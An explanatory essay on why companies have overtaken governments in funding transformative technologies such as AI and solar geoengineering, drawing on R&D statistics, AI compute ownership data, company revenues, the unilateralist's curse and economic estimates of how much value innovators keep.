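# Why companies may develop transformative technologies before governments do, and what that does to the risks

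## How did the development of powerful technologies move from governments to companies?

A transformative technology is one that would affect the economy, security or human survival far more than ordinary innovations do. Nuclear weapons are the clearest example, since a single bomb can destroy a city. The US government funded and directed the development of the first ones. Artificial intelligence (AI) is the technology people now most often put in the same class, and companies pay for nearly all of the most advanced work on it. Whether companies or governments develop a technology matters for both speed and safety, because they have different incentives and answer to different people.

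A *commercial developer* is an organisation that pays for development mainly from investors and sales, whatever its legal form. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is one even though it is a public benefit corporation. A *public programme* is a project that a government funds and directs, even when contractors do the work. Apollo was a public programme, even though Grumman, a private aircraft maker, built the lunar lander.

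The remaining terms describe who gains from a technology and who is harmed by it. *Value capture*, or appropriability, is the share of a technology's total benefit that its developer keeps as profit. A drug company that makes a $10 profit on a treatment worth $100 to the patient captures a tenth. A *spillover* is a benefit of research that goes to people who did not pay for it. For example, Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017, and Google's rivals built products on it. An *external harm* is harm to people outside the firm that therefore does not appear in its accounts, such as when a chemical plant pollutes a river that a town downstream drinks from.

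### The wartime research office

Government dominance of research was still fairly new in the middle of the twentieth century. Before 1940 the US government paid for only a small part of the country's research, and much of what it paid for was agricultural. Privately funded work had produced the telephone, the aeroplane and nylon. In June 1940, during the Second World War, Vannevar Bush, an electrical engineer who ran the Carnegie Institution of Washington, persuaded President Roosevelt to set up a civilian committee on military research. A year later Roosevelt put him in charge of a larger body, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD).

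Bush's office, OSRD, signed contracts with universities and companies instead of building a chain of government laboratories. The contractors did the research with their own staff, and the government covered the cost. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed radar sets on these terms, and OSRD's medical committee backed the work on penicillin. OSRD also managed the atomic bomb project before the Army took it over as the Manhattan Project. Gross and Sampat, in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, observe that people who want a government crash programme often invoke the Manhattan Project, although atomic fission was one of dozens of programmes that OSRD started and managed. They think parts of the OSRD model still apply in a crisis, but they warn against extending it to other settings. The warning seems right, because in 1942 nobody disputed who the customer was or what the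 work was for, and peacetime research rarely has that advantage.

*America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) used data on every invention that OSRD funded and found that the wartime spending set off clusters of technology firms across the country, with more high-tech start-ups and jobs. These effects lasted until at least the 1970s. The largest public research effort of its day therefore helped build the private sector that later outspent it.

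OSRD closed soon after the war. Bush had argued in his 1945 report *Science, the Endless Frontier* that the federal government should keep funding research in peacetime, and Congress founded the National Science Foundation in 1950. The Cold War and the space race then pushed federal research spending far beyond what Bush had asked for.

### Sixty years of research money

The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), the US agency that tracks spending on research and development (R&D), has data from 1953 onward. In the table, the yearly shares of gross domestic product (GDP) come from NCSES's *Long-Term Trends Show Decline in Federally Funded R&D* (2025), and the 2024 estimates and inflation-adjusted amounts come from its *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* (2026).

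| Year | Federal funding, % of GDP | Business funding, % of GDP | Federal funding, billions of 2017 dollars | Part of the federal money that companies spent doing the work, billions of 2017 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1953 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 20.7 | 10.6 |
| 1964 | 1.86 | 0.86 | 78.4 | 44.6 |
| 1980 | 1.05 | 1.08 | 76.2 | 32.4 |
| 2000 | 0.66 | 1.81 | 92.5 | 23.5 |
| 2024 (estimate) | 0.63 | 2.54 | 148.2 | 28.3 |

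The federal government was already the largest funder of American R&D in 1953, and its funding nearly quadrupled in real terms over the next eleven years. At the peak in 1964, it funded 67 percent of all American R&D, while business funded 31 percent. Business funding narrowly passed federal funding in 1980 and has been larger every year since. NCSES estimates that in 2024 business funded about 75 percent of the total ($592 billion of $792 billion in constant 2017 dollars) and the federal government funded about 19 percent.

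Federal funding of R&D almost doubled between 1964 and 2024, after inflation. Judging by the same figures, the US economy grew more than fivefold over that period and business funding of R&D grew about sixteenfold, so federal funding shrank relative to both. Federal funding also fell in real terms at times. It dropped by a fifth between 1966 and 1975, as the Apollo programme peaked and wound down, and fell again for about a decade from the late 1980s, as the Cold War ended.

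NCSES builds the series from annual surveys of the organisations that fund and carry out research. The 2024 business figures are based largely on the spending companies forecast in the 2023 survey. In that survey, some companies also stopped counting spending that had never met the definition of R&D, which lowered the business total and makes it less comparable with earlier years. These problems amount to a few percentage points, too little to explain the fall of almost fifty points in the federal share.

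A bigger limitation is that R&D is a very broad category. About two-thirds of it is experimental development, which mostly means using existing knowledge to make new or better products, and includes both reformulated detergents and new kinds of reactors. The series therefore shows who pays for American R&D overall, but not who pays for any particular powerful technology, which has to be examined separately.

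### The same shift in AI, in about six years

The most capable AI models are trained on very large numbers of specialised chips, so ownership of the machines that contain them is a reasonable first measure of who can build such models. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 of these machines that started up between 2019 and early 2025, and includes older ones where possible. Each system had to contain chips suited to AI work and reach at least 1 percent of the performance of the world's leading AI supercomputer at the time. The paper classes ownership as private if the owner is a company, public if it is a government body or a university, and mixed if ownership is joint or if a private project drew more than a quarter of its funding from a government.

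By that classification, companies' share of the dataset's total performance rose from less than 40 percent in 2019 to about 80 percent in 2025, while the public share fell from about 60 percent to about 15 percent. The leading machine in 2019, Summit at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, had about 28,000 chips and cost about $200 million. The leading machine in March 2025, Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, had 200,000 chips and an estimated hardware cost of $7 billion. The largest known public machine at that date, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had 22 percent of Colossus's performance.

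Here too the public sector kept growing. Epoch AI, the research institute that maintains the dataset, estimates that the total computing power of public clusters grew by a factor of 1.8 a year. Private clusters grew by a factor of 2.7 a year, and over six years that difference is enough to turn a minority share into a dominant one.

Pilz and colleagues estimate that their dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. They compiled it from public information such as company announcements, an existing ranking of supercomputers and thousands of web searches. It includes about half of Meta's capacity, none of Apple's, and less than 4 percent of the chips that Google designs for itself. Governments publicise their machines much more readily than companies do, so the dataset almost certainly undercounts private capacity. Pilz and colleagues conclude that the true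 shift towards companies may be even larger than the one they measured, which is possible but not certain. If Google and others also had large unreported systems in 2019, then the starting figure of 40 percent for the private share is too low as well, and part of the apparent shift happened earlier. The undercounting does suggest that companies own at least as large a share of today's capacity as the dataset shows.

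A second series avoids some of this problem by starting from chip sales. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates how many AI chips the main manufacturers have sold, then assigns them to buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. Sellers' revenue includes chips bought by owners who never announce their machines. *AI Chip Owners* estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63 percent at the start of 2024. The share held by all companies must be higher, since those five do not include xAI, the specialist cloud firms or any Chinese company. But the estimates are weak before 2023, leave out smuggled chips, put a significant minority of the total under "other" owners, and do not clearly separate out governments' share.

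Industry also produces most notable AI models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) attributes 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 to industry (just under 92 percent), one to universities alone, and five to collaborations between industry and academia. The count comes from a list that Epoch AI compiles by hand, choosing models that advanced the state of the art, drew many citations or had historical significance. The list is incomplete, and the totals for past years change as Epoch adds entries. It also counts each release separately, so OpenAI alone accounts for 19 of the 95. It cannot include classified government models or models that companies never disclose. Still, governments would need many very good secret models to alter the conclusion that industry leads, and they would need computing facilities to run them.

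Ownership figures understate public use of AI supercomputers. Many privately owned machines are open to any paying customer through cloud services, so a government agency or a university can use computing power that the statistics record as private. For universities, the difference between use and ownership is probably modest at the frontier, because renting more than a few thousand chips, even briefly, costs more than most academic groups can afford. Governments can afford more, but the ownership datasets don't show how much they rent.

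Renting matters even more inside the industry. A *frontier AI developer* is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Two of the best known, OpenAI and Anthropic, own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and others. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a median estimate of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 equal to about 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a plausible range from 1.25 to 2.2 million. The ownership series counts nearly all of that capacity as belonging to the companies OpenAI rents from. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories within Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Much of the remainder serves other cloud customers or does jobs like ranking advertisements.

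### Who pays, who does the work, and who decides

When people say that technology has "moved to the private sector", they may mean that companies now pay for its development, do the work, or decide what to build and when to release it, and these changes have not happened together.

Who carries out research has changed less than who pays for it. In 1964, at the height of federal funding, companies carried out 57 percent of the research that the federal government paid for. Together with the research that business funded itself, this came to close to 70 percent of all American R&D that year. The same calculation for 2024 gives a little under 80 percent. (Both totals are slightly too high, because some business money goes to universities.) Over the same period, the share of R&D that business paid for rose from 31 to 75 percent. An engineer at an aerospace contractor in 1964 worked for a private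 employer, as an engineer at an AI company does today, but was spending taxpayers' money on a machine that the Air Force or NASA had specified.

Federal research money has meanwhile shifted away from companies. They now do only 19 percent of the research that the federal government funds, and government laboratories and universities do most of the rest. The government once hired industry on a vast scale to build what it wanted, but that spending has since shrunk, both in real dollars and as a share of federal research funding.

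Who decides is the hardest of the three to measure. Under OSRD, Bush's office both funded the research and chose the problems. At a frontier AI developer, investors supply much of the money and a cloud company may own the machines, but the developer's own managers choose what to train and when to release it, within the limits of the law. None of the series above records who makes those choices. NCSES tracks funders and performers, and the computing datasets track owners and users.

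A government can also influence a technology without funding it. The US Food and Drug Administration funds very little of the development of new medicines, but it can keep any of them off the American market. Conversely, an agency that buys access to a finished AI model pays for it without having had any part in deciding how the company trained it.

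## What makes a company willing to go first?

A company usually pays for a transformative technology in stages. It develops a version good enough to sell, then funds the next one with revenue and money from investors who hope for larger sales. Its managers can continue without winning a public vote, and much of the damage from a disaster would fall on people outside the company. This process can take a company far ahead of governments if the technology has paying customers early, but companies mostly stay out or stay small if it doesn't.

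### Selling an unfinished technology

OpenAI began selling access to its language model GPT-3 in 2020. The model got simple arithmetic wrong, but start-ups paid for it because it wrote fluent paragraphs, which were useful on their own. Most large projects, such as bridges, earn nothing until they are finished, but a developer can sell a model that does a tenth of a programmer's work and spend the proceeds on training a better one.

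The proceeds can grow very quickly. AI companies usually report *run-rate revenue*, which is recent sales scaled up to a full year rather than the actual sales of the past year. Anthropic gave a run rate of about $81 billion for 31 October 2026, or about $6.75 billion a month, in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026) gives actual revenue of $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026, more than three times the revenue for all of 2025.

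Much of the money goes on computing. PYMNTS reports that Anthropic earned $1.70 for every dollar it spent on computing in the third quarter, which implies it spent about $10 billion, and that it made an adjusted profit (one that leaves out some costs). But EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and related infrastructure, and expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030. That averages more than $100 billion a year, which is more than its run-rate revenue. Anthropic can honour those contracts only if its sales keep growing or investors keep supplying money, which gives it a strong reason not to slow down.

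Growth on this scale may not last. Anthropic's growth slowed to 45 percent in the third quarter, apparently compared with the previous quarter. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026) cites a warning in the company's filing that growth may slow sharply. Investors had already cut their year-end forecasts to about $74 billion, but the run rate Anthropic then reported for October was higher.

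Some of the other revenue figures rest on unnamed sources. Reuters (August 2026), in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, took its figure for the end of July from one unnamed person. PYMNTS puts OpenAI's run rate near $50 billion, while Axios (September 2026), in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, relied on unnamed sources for its much higher number. Because these figures differ so much, OpenAI's current sales are best treated as uncertain.

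The companies that own the data centres are spending even more. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collects the forecasts that four of them gave investors for capital spending (money for long-lived assets such as buildings and chips).

| Planned capital spending for 2026, billions of dollars | January 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
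| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140+ (Fitzgerald's estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Total | 640+ | 720–745 | 720–740 |

All but one of these figures come from the companies' own guidance. They somewhat overstate AI spending because they include Amazon's warehouses, but most of the money in the third quarter went on chips and server sites, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a Russian summary of Financial Times reporting.

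Sales no longer cover spending at Alphabet, Meta and Amazon. In the third quarter of 2025, the three companies together had $36.4 billion left after running costs and capital spending. A year later, they were $45.2 billion short, Finance.ua reports. Alphabet planned to sell $85 billion of securities and Meta $95 billion. Investors are now funding the next stage because they expect customers to come later.

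Investors could change their minds about AI spending. The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) reports that their patience is wearing thin and that Alphabet lost nearly $500 billion of market value in one day after its October results. Alphabet kept its spending plan anyway.

### Limited losses and few deciders

Investors will also fund a technology that will probably fail if success would be lucrative enough. Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American start-up, wants to cool the Earth by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere, a form of solar geoengineering. *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed* (Hiar, 2026) reports that the company has raised $75 million since 2023. It once showed investors a 2023 forecast of about $1.5 billion in yearly revenue from as early as 2035, though it says the forecast no longer reflects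 its thinking. If we assume that a company with those sales would be worth five times its revenue, its value would be $7.5 billion. Investors who had put in $75 million and owned the whole company would then break even, on average, with a 1 percent chance of success. If they owned a third of it, they would need a 3 percent chance, and a higher one to compensate for the wait. This is why a venture fund can reasonably back a project that most experts expect to fail. The fund holds many such stakes and can lose no more on each than it put in.

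The company's own losses are limited too. Imagine a firm worth $2 billion with a project that has a 10 percent chance of earning $10 billion and a 10 percent chance of doing $200 billion of damage to other people. The project's expected value for society is minus $19 billion. But if the damage happens, courts can take no more than the firm's $2 billion, so the expected value for the firm is plus $0.8 billion. It is higher still if nobody can prove who caused the damage. Lawsuits, regulators, customers and managers' consciences can make a firm take some account of harm to others, but none of them makes it count the full amount when the harm could exceed everything the firm owns.

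Very few people have to agree before a company goes ahead. In 2022, Luke Iseman and Andrew Song founded Make Sunsets, an American start-up that releases sulphur dioxide from balloons to reflect sunlight. According to Green Prophet's *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (2026), it was active in Mexico that year, and the Mexican government did not announce plans to prohibit such experiments until January 2023. Decisions at much larger companies can rest with equally few people. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, so shareholders who disliked its spending plans in October 2026 could sell their shares but could not overrule him.

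In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) sets out what a group of democracies would need to build their own frontier AI model. Governments would have to pay for it, because these countries' capital markets are too shallow. Several countries would have to make a binding commitment to stay in, and the project would have to survive American pressure and what he calls "fickle electorates". Leicht acknowledges that some readers will take his plan as proof that such a project could never work.

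Governments can also act on the decision of a few people when they work in secret. Most members of Congress approved money for the Manhattan Project without knowing what it was for. But such secrecy is hard to maintain outside a war, while a company can decide quickly without an emergency.

### When there is nothing to sell early

An unfinished atomic bomb had no military use, and no private person could lawfully use a finished one. Governments were therefore the only possible customers, and no investor would have paid for the project in the hope of later sales. The companies that worked on the first bombs did so as government contractors. The chemical company DuPont, for example, built the plutonium works at Hanford for its expenses plus a fee of one dollar.

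Solar geoengineering is in a similar position today, except that start-ups have entered the field. Stardust, the better funded of the two companies above, has raised $75 million in total, including the round reported in *Stardust Solutions, a Geoengineering Startup, Raises $60 Million* (Meyer, 2025). *Stardust's solar geoengineered $10 billion plan to blot out the sun* (Green Prophet, 2026) gave the same total in September 2026 and named Lowercarbon Capital as the lead investor, alongside Exor, the investment company of Italy's Agnelli family. According to SRM360, Stardust has become the largest single recipient of money in a field otherwise dominated by non-profits and public research institutions.

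Stardust has not published a detailed business model, but it hopes governments will one day pay to use its technology. It is seeking patents on its silica particles, which measure half a thousandth of a millimetre, and on the systems for spraying and tracking them. Its chief executive, Yanai Yedvab, told Meyer that nobody would deploy the technology until governments authorised it. Analysts who spoke to Hiar thought the United States and China would probably both have to support the plan, or at least tolerate it, before investors got their money back. Stardust's $75 million is about what Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together spend in an hour, and until governments agree, the company has no product to sell.

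Make Sunsets sells "cooling credits" to private customers. Each credit stands for the company's own estimate of how much temporary cooling its particles produce. Nobody has independently shown that its releases measurably lower global temperatures. The company took in $32,265 in October 2026, its first profitable month, and $10,328 in November, according to unaudited figures reported by Green Prophet. Sales like these pay for more balloons, but they won't pay for spraying millions of tonnes of material into the stratosphere, which is the scale Stardust has in mind.

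A company can go first without an early product to sell. Biotechnology investors pay for years of work on drugs that earn nothing before approval, because they know that patients and insurers will pay for a drug that works. Stardust's backers cannot be sure that any government will ever buy its technology. Early sales matter even less when a technology is cheap, since a company that can pay for all of the development at the start doesn't have to raise money for a next stage. Companies depend most on early sales when each stage costs many times more than the last, as in AI.

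### How the roles change as a technology matures

The bomb and the language model are extreme cases, and many technologies pass from public to private hands as they develop. In *Who will govern artificial intelligence?*, Leung (2019) models this process for technologies with many uses, great economic value and a substantial effect on national security. She divides their history into three phases and follows the government, companies and researchers through each.

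| | Emergence and promise | Commercialisation and proliferation | Consolidation and contestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerospace | 1957–1991 | 1992–2000 | from 2001 |
| Biotechnology | 1953–1979 | 1980–2000 | from 2001 |
| Cryptography | 1970–1980 | 1981–1990 | from 1991 |
| AI | 1956–2012 | from 2013 | not reached in 2019 |

Researchers matter most early on, when progress depends on new scientific ideas and there is little to sell. In Leung's model, they want to pursue their work and publish it openly, but they depend on outside funding and must accept its conditions. Companies matter more as it becomes possible to turn the research into products, which they do best. Their main goal is profit, and they see the military as one more customer. The government wants economic growth, better weapons and protection against misuse. It can fund research and, unlike the others, change the law.

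For a while, the aims of companies and the government are compatible. Companies want research to build on and a friendly market, and the government wants products that only those companies can make. Later, the government tries to stop companies and researchers from passing knowledge, skilled people and technology to foreign rivals, but the companies still want to sell abroad.

By Leung's dates, the first phase lasted 56 years for AI and 34 for aerospace. Companies that "go first" are therefore usually first with a product, after decades of research that they mostly did not pay for. By entering at that point, they avoid the longest and least profitable part of the work.

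In 2019, Leung also predicted that the law would constrain AI companies more, the government would press them to serve national defence, researchers would lose political influence, and the state would control the technology with tools such as export controls. The prediction about export controls has held up well. In June 2026, as Leicht describes, the US government used them to shut down Fable 5, Anthropic's leading model. But his account differs from what Leung's model would suggest, because the government was concerned about domestic cybersecurity and used export controls as the strongest tool it had at short notice.

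Her evidence has limits. She used the three historical cases partly to refine the model, so their agreement with it supports it less than a fresh test would. All three come from the United States. She also left out nuclear technology, which she rated high on economic value and relevance to security but low on generality of use. Her account therefore gives little guidance about technologies with few commercial uses.

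### Why the most optimistic company moves first

When several companies can build the technology, a further problem arises even if all of them mean well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of agents that all want what is best for everyone and can each carry out a project without the others' consent. Each agent goes ahead if it estimates that the project would do more good than harm, but each estimate contains a random error. A harmful project therefore goes ahead if even one agent's error is large enough to make it look good. Because of this problem, known as the *unilateralist's curse*, the outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate rather than the average.

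If each of N agents has an independent probability p of wrongly judging a harmful project worthwhile, the probability that at least one proceeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If five firms each independently have a 10 percent chance of mistakenly going ahead, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41 percent. With ten firms, it rises to about 65 percent. A single decider with the same judgement would make the mistake only 10 percent of the time.

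In Bostrom and colleagues' fuller version, p, the chance that an agent wrongly goes ahead, depends on how bad the project is. Each agent sees the project's true value plus an error drawn from a normal distribution. When the true value is one standard deviation below zero, a single agent wrongly goes ahead about 16 percent of the time, and at least one agent in a group of four does so about half the time. Plainly terrible projects are fairly unlikely to go ahead, since an agent would have to make an enormous error to favor one, but someone nearly always carries out a mildly harmful project.

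The 41 percent figure depends on the firms making their mistakes independently, and real firms do not. AI developers read the same papers, hire from one another and share investors. If all five always reached the same conclusion, they would act as one and the figure would fall back to 10 percent. If they shared one judgement half the time and judged independently the other half, it would be about 25 percent. In an earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) acknowledge that real agents are likely to have overlapping information, which makes the model far more complicated.

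Correlation is less reassuring if the firms agree because they are all overly optimistic. If shared optimism raised each firm's chance of error from 10 to 30 percent, five firms that always agreed would wrongly go ahead 30 percent of the time, and at least one of five independent firms would do so 83 percent of the time. There is reason to expect some shared optimism, because people who think a technology too dangerous to build tend not to start companies to build it. Bostrom and colleagues similarly note that a vote among everyone able to carry out a project would leave out those who had decided against it and never acquired the means.

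The profit motive makes the problem worse. In the model, every agent cares only about the common good, but Bostrom and colleagues observe that a self-interested firm can go wrong by overestimating what it stands to gain, or by estimating its gain correctly and proceeding even though everyone else loses.

The argument applies to governments as well as companies. In one of the paper's examples, each of twenty countries could cool the planet with sulphate particles, and all but one decide against it. Handing a technology to governments helps only if it reduces the number of independent deciders, which wouldn't happen if five rival national programmes replaced five companies.

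In theory, each agent could correct for the curse on its own by asking how good the project is likely to be given that nobody else has chosen to do it, and therefore requiring a higher estimate before acting. Bostrom and colleagues work this out for a case in which true values and errors both have a standard deviation of one. With two agents, each should act only if its estimate exceeds 0.54, and with four the threshold rises to 1. To apply such a rule, a firm has to know roughly how many others could act and trust them to be equally cautious. A firm that expects a rival to go ahead anyway gains little by raising its own threshold.

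One objection is that people who acted without permission have done a lot of good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, the US government's secret history of the Vietnam War, although most officials with access to them would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues raise this case and concede that their advice might have done harm if everyone in the past had followed it. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* takes that concession as a reason to think that unilateral action has been beneficial on balance. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people in earlier centuries may have been too deferential for other reasons, so that a push towards independent action happened to help, and they suggest that people remember the successes better than the failures. Both replies are plausible, but neither comes with a count of cases. The objection is fair for a project that can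 be stopped and undone, but much weaker where the first mistake might be permanent.

### Founders who want a safer company in front

Some founders say they entered the field because they thought the technology was dangerous. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk, in an email later disclosed in litigation between them, that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They and others founded OpenAI that December. In 2021 a group of former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which has argued publicly that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier. Leung's model assumes that companies pursue profit, so it leaves out this motive, which can make a company more willing to go first than profit alone would. Founders who believe that a reckless rival will otherwise win have a reason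 to press on even when the odds are poor enough to deter someone who thinks only of money.

The argument is sound if its premises are true. If others would build the technology just as soon, staying out would not prevent it, and a careful leader could use its lead for safety research or to persuade others to accept a common rule. But each founder has to estimate how soon the others would get there and how much more careful their own company would be, and people tend to flatter themselves in such judgements. Several founders can also believe at once that their own company would be the more careful one. OpenAI was meant to be a safer alternative to Google, and Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI with the same aim. Each decision, whatever its merits, added another company able to build frontier AI.

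An older case shows how the estimate can go wrong. In 1939, the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first he resolved to tell nobody. According to Bostrom and colleagues, he changed his mind when war broke out because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, and he thereby set off Britain's atomic project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively.

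Outsiders also need a way to check a company's claim to be safer. Yedvab has said that Stardust's investors want a "safe and responsible and controlled option" for reflecting sunlight. Shuchi Talati, who runs a non-profit that works on the governance of solar geoengineering, told Hiar that companies like his "cannot create their own principles and then applaud themselves for following them". Her objection applies even to a sincere founder, because the outsiders who would bear the harm cannot tell a careful company from one that merely believes it is careful unless someone independent can inspect its work.

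## How much of the value can the developer keep?

Investors back a new technology for the profit its developer will make, which is usually a small part of the technology's value to society. Innovators in the United States keep about 2 percent of that value, according to one well-known estimate. Because the share is so low, companies are unwilling to build some valuable technologies. Those that do build one look for ways to keep more of the value, and some of those ways make the technology riskier.

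### Why innovators keep so little

In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), the economist Kenneth Arrow argued that knowledge is expensive to produce, cheap to copy and hard to sell. Buyers cannot judge what an idea is worth until they have seen it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it. A patent helps because the inventor can show the idea and still charge for it. But patents expire, rivals design around them, and selling a product shows competitors what is possible.

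Arrow also saw a drawback to stronger protection. Letting one more person use an existing idea costs almost nothing, so any charge for it turns away some people who would have benefited. Society gains from promising a large reward before an invention exists, but from letting everyone use it freely once it does.

Once rivals can copy a product, they compete on price. When a drug's patent runs out and several generic makers enter the market, the price often falls by 80 percent or more. The drug works as well as before, but patients and insurers now keep most of the value.

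Even an inventor whose product is hard to copy may have to share the profit. In *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986), David Teece pointed out that an invention usually needs *complementary assets* to make money, such as factories, a sales force or a repair service. The British company EMI developed the CT scanner in the early 1970s. Because the machine was complicated, hospitals also wanted training and maintenance, which General Electric was much better placed to provide. EMI lost its lead in the American market within about six years and soon left the business.

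Teece concluded that an inventor with strong legal protection can safely license the idea and let others make the product. If copying is easy, most of the profit goes to whoever owns the scarce complementary assets needed to make and sell the product, so the inventor needs to build or buy them early. AI developers that rent their computers from larger companies face this problem.

### Estimates of the share

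William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, made the best-known estimate in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004). Schumpeterian profits, named after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, are those a firm earns from innovating, beyond the ordinary return on its capital. Profits rise along with productivity if innovators keep the gains from cheaper production, whereas prices fall if competition passes those gains on to customers. Nordhaus used this relationship to estimate how much of the gains producers kept in the US economy, excluding farming, between 1948 and 2001.

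Nordhaus estimated that innovators at first keep about 7 percent of the gain and that this share shrinks by about 20 percent a year. Suppose an innovation is worth $100 a year to society indefinitely. The innovator gets $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and less than $1 by the tenth. He put the innovators' share of the total gain at about 2.2 percent. The example gives the same figure if future amounts count for 9 percent less with each year of delay, and about 1.4 percent if they count for 5 percent less.

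Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, added estimates for major industries and reached the same conclusion. The alchemist in the title might expect to become immensely rich by turning lead into gold, but the price of gold would collapse once others learned how to do it.

The 2.2 percent is an average for a whole economy, so it is a poor guide to any one technology. Some drugmakers keep far more than that while their patents last. The total gain also includes productivity growth that no company set out to create, such as growth from better schooling or publicly funded science, which makes the share look smaller than it would for technologies that companies deliberately built. But productivity statistics miss much of the benefit of entirely new products, which makes the share look larger.

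Studies of individual companies find a smaller gap. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, found that R&D by US firms returned at least twice as much to society as to the firm that paid for it. A company's research can help other companies by giving them useful knowledge, or hurt them by taking away their customers, which economists call *business stealing*. To separate these effects, the study measured how similar any two firms were in the technologies they patented and, separately, in the products they sold. A camera maker and a car maker might both patent image sensors without competing for customers. If the camera maker does better when the car maker spends more on research, knowledge has probably spilled over.

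A boom in sensors could also help both companies at once, which would look like a spillover. To separate the two effects, Bloom and colleagues used changes in federal and state tax incentives, which make research cheaper for some firms than for others regardless of how promising their technology is. They also found that research by smaller firms had lower social returns, because those firms tend to work in technological niches where fewer others can use the results.

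In *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?* (2019), Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen repeated the exercise with data up to 2015 and 1,985 firms instead of 705. They estimated that an extra dollar of R&D returned 58 percent to society and 14 percent to the firm, so the firm got slightly under a quarter of the social return. But some of the evidence for spillovers weakened under a stricter test in an earlier version of the paper, *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?* (2018). When the calculation included the tax incentives, the link between a firm's market value and research by its technological neighbours shrank by two-thirds, while the link between that research and the firm's productivity changed little.

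The two figures, a quarter and 2.2 percent, measure different things. Lucking and colleagues estimated the return on an additional dollar of research at listed companies that hold patents, and measured spillovers to other companies in that group. Nordhaus compared innovators' profits with the gains from all productivity growth, most of which reached consumers through lower prices. By both estimates, most of the benefit goes to people who did not pay for the research.

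Companies can spend too much on research when most of the profit comes from taking rivals' customers, which is called business stealing. This complicates the usual conclusion that they do too little. A company that develops a cholesterol pill almost identical to an existing one may earn billions by winning over the other maker's patients, although the patients are hardly better off. Lucking and colleagues found that spillovers outweighed business stealing on average, but the reverse could still be true in particular markets.

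The share a company can keep also affects which projects it chooses. In *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (2015), Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams found that companies ran fewer drug trials for early-stage cancers than for late-stage ones, and that the imbalance was greater for privately funded trials than for publicly funded ones. Trials for early-stage cancers take longer because the patients live longer, so it takes more time to find out whether a drug helped them. Longer trials leave less time to sell the drug under patent. A patent normally lasts 20 years from filing, and companies usually file before they begin testing on patients, so a drug that takes 4 years to test has up to 16 years of protected sales, while one that takes 14 years has at most 6. Companies ran more trials for some blood cancers, where regulators accept earlier signs that a drug works. This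 suggests that the delay itself deters companies, and not just the difficulty of the science.

### When the company and society disagree

A simple model shows how the share a company keeps affects its decisions. Let C be the cost of a project, p the chance that it succeeds, V its total benefit if it does, and k the share of V that the company keeps. Let D be the expected external harm from the attempt. If nobody makes the company pay for that harm, it will invest if

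p·k·V > C.

Society gains from the project if

p·V − D > C.

Suppose the project costs $10 million and has a 50 percent chance of producing $400 million of benefits. The company then needs to keep more than 5 percent of the benefits to expect a profit.

| | No external harm (D = 0) | Expected external harm of $250 million |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps 2 percent and expects $4 million | Company stays out, and society misses a gain of $190 million | Company stays out, and society avoids a loss of $60 million |
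| Company keeps 10 percent and expects $20 million | Company goes ahead, and society gains $190 million | Company goes ahead, and society loses $60 million |

If the company keeps 2 percent of the value, it pursues neither the harmless project nor the dangerous one. It avoids the dangerous one only because it would lose money. If better equipment cut the cost from $10 million to $3 million, the company would go ahead with either project, and the dangerous one would still leave society $53 million worse off. A large enough market would also make both projects profitable. The company's small share of the value therefore delays harmless technologies, but it isn't enough by itself to stop dangerous ones.

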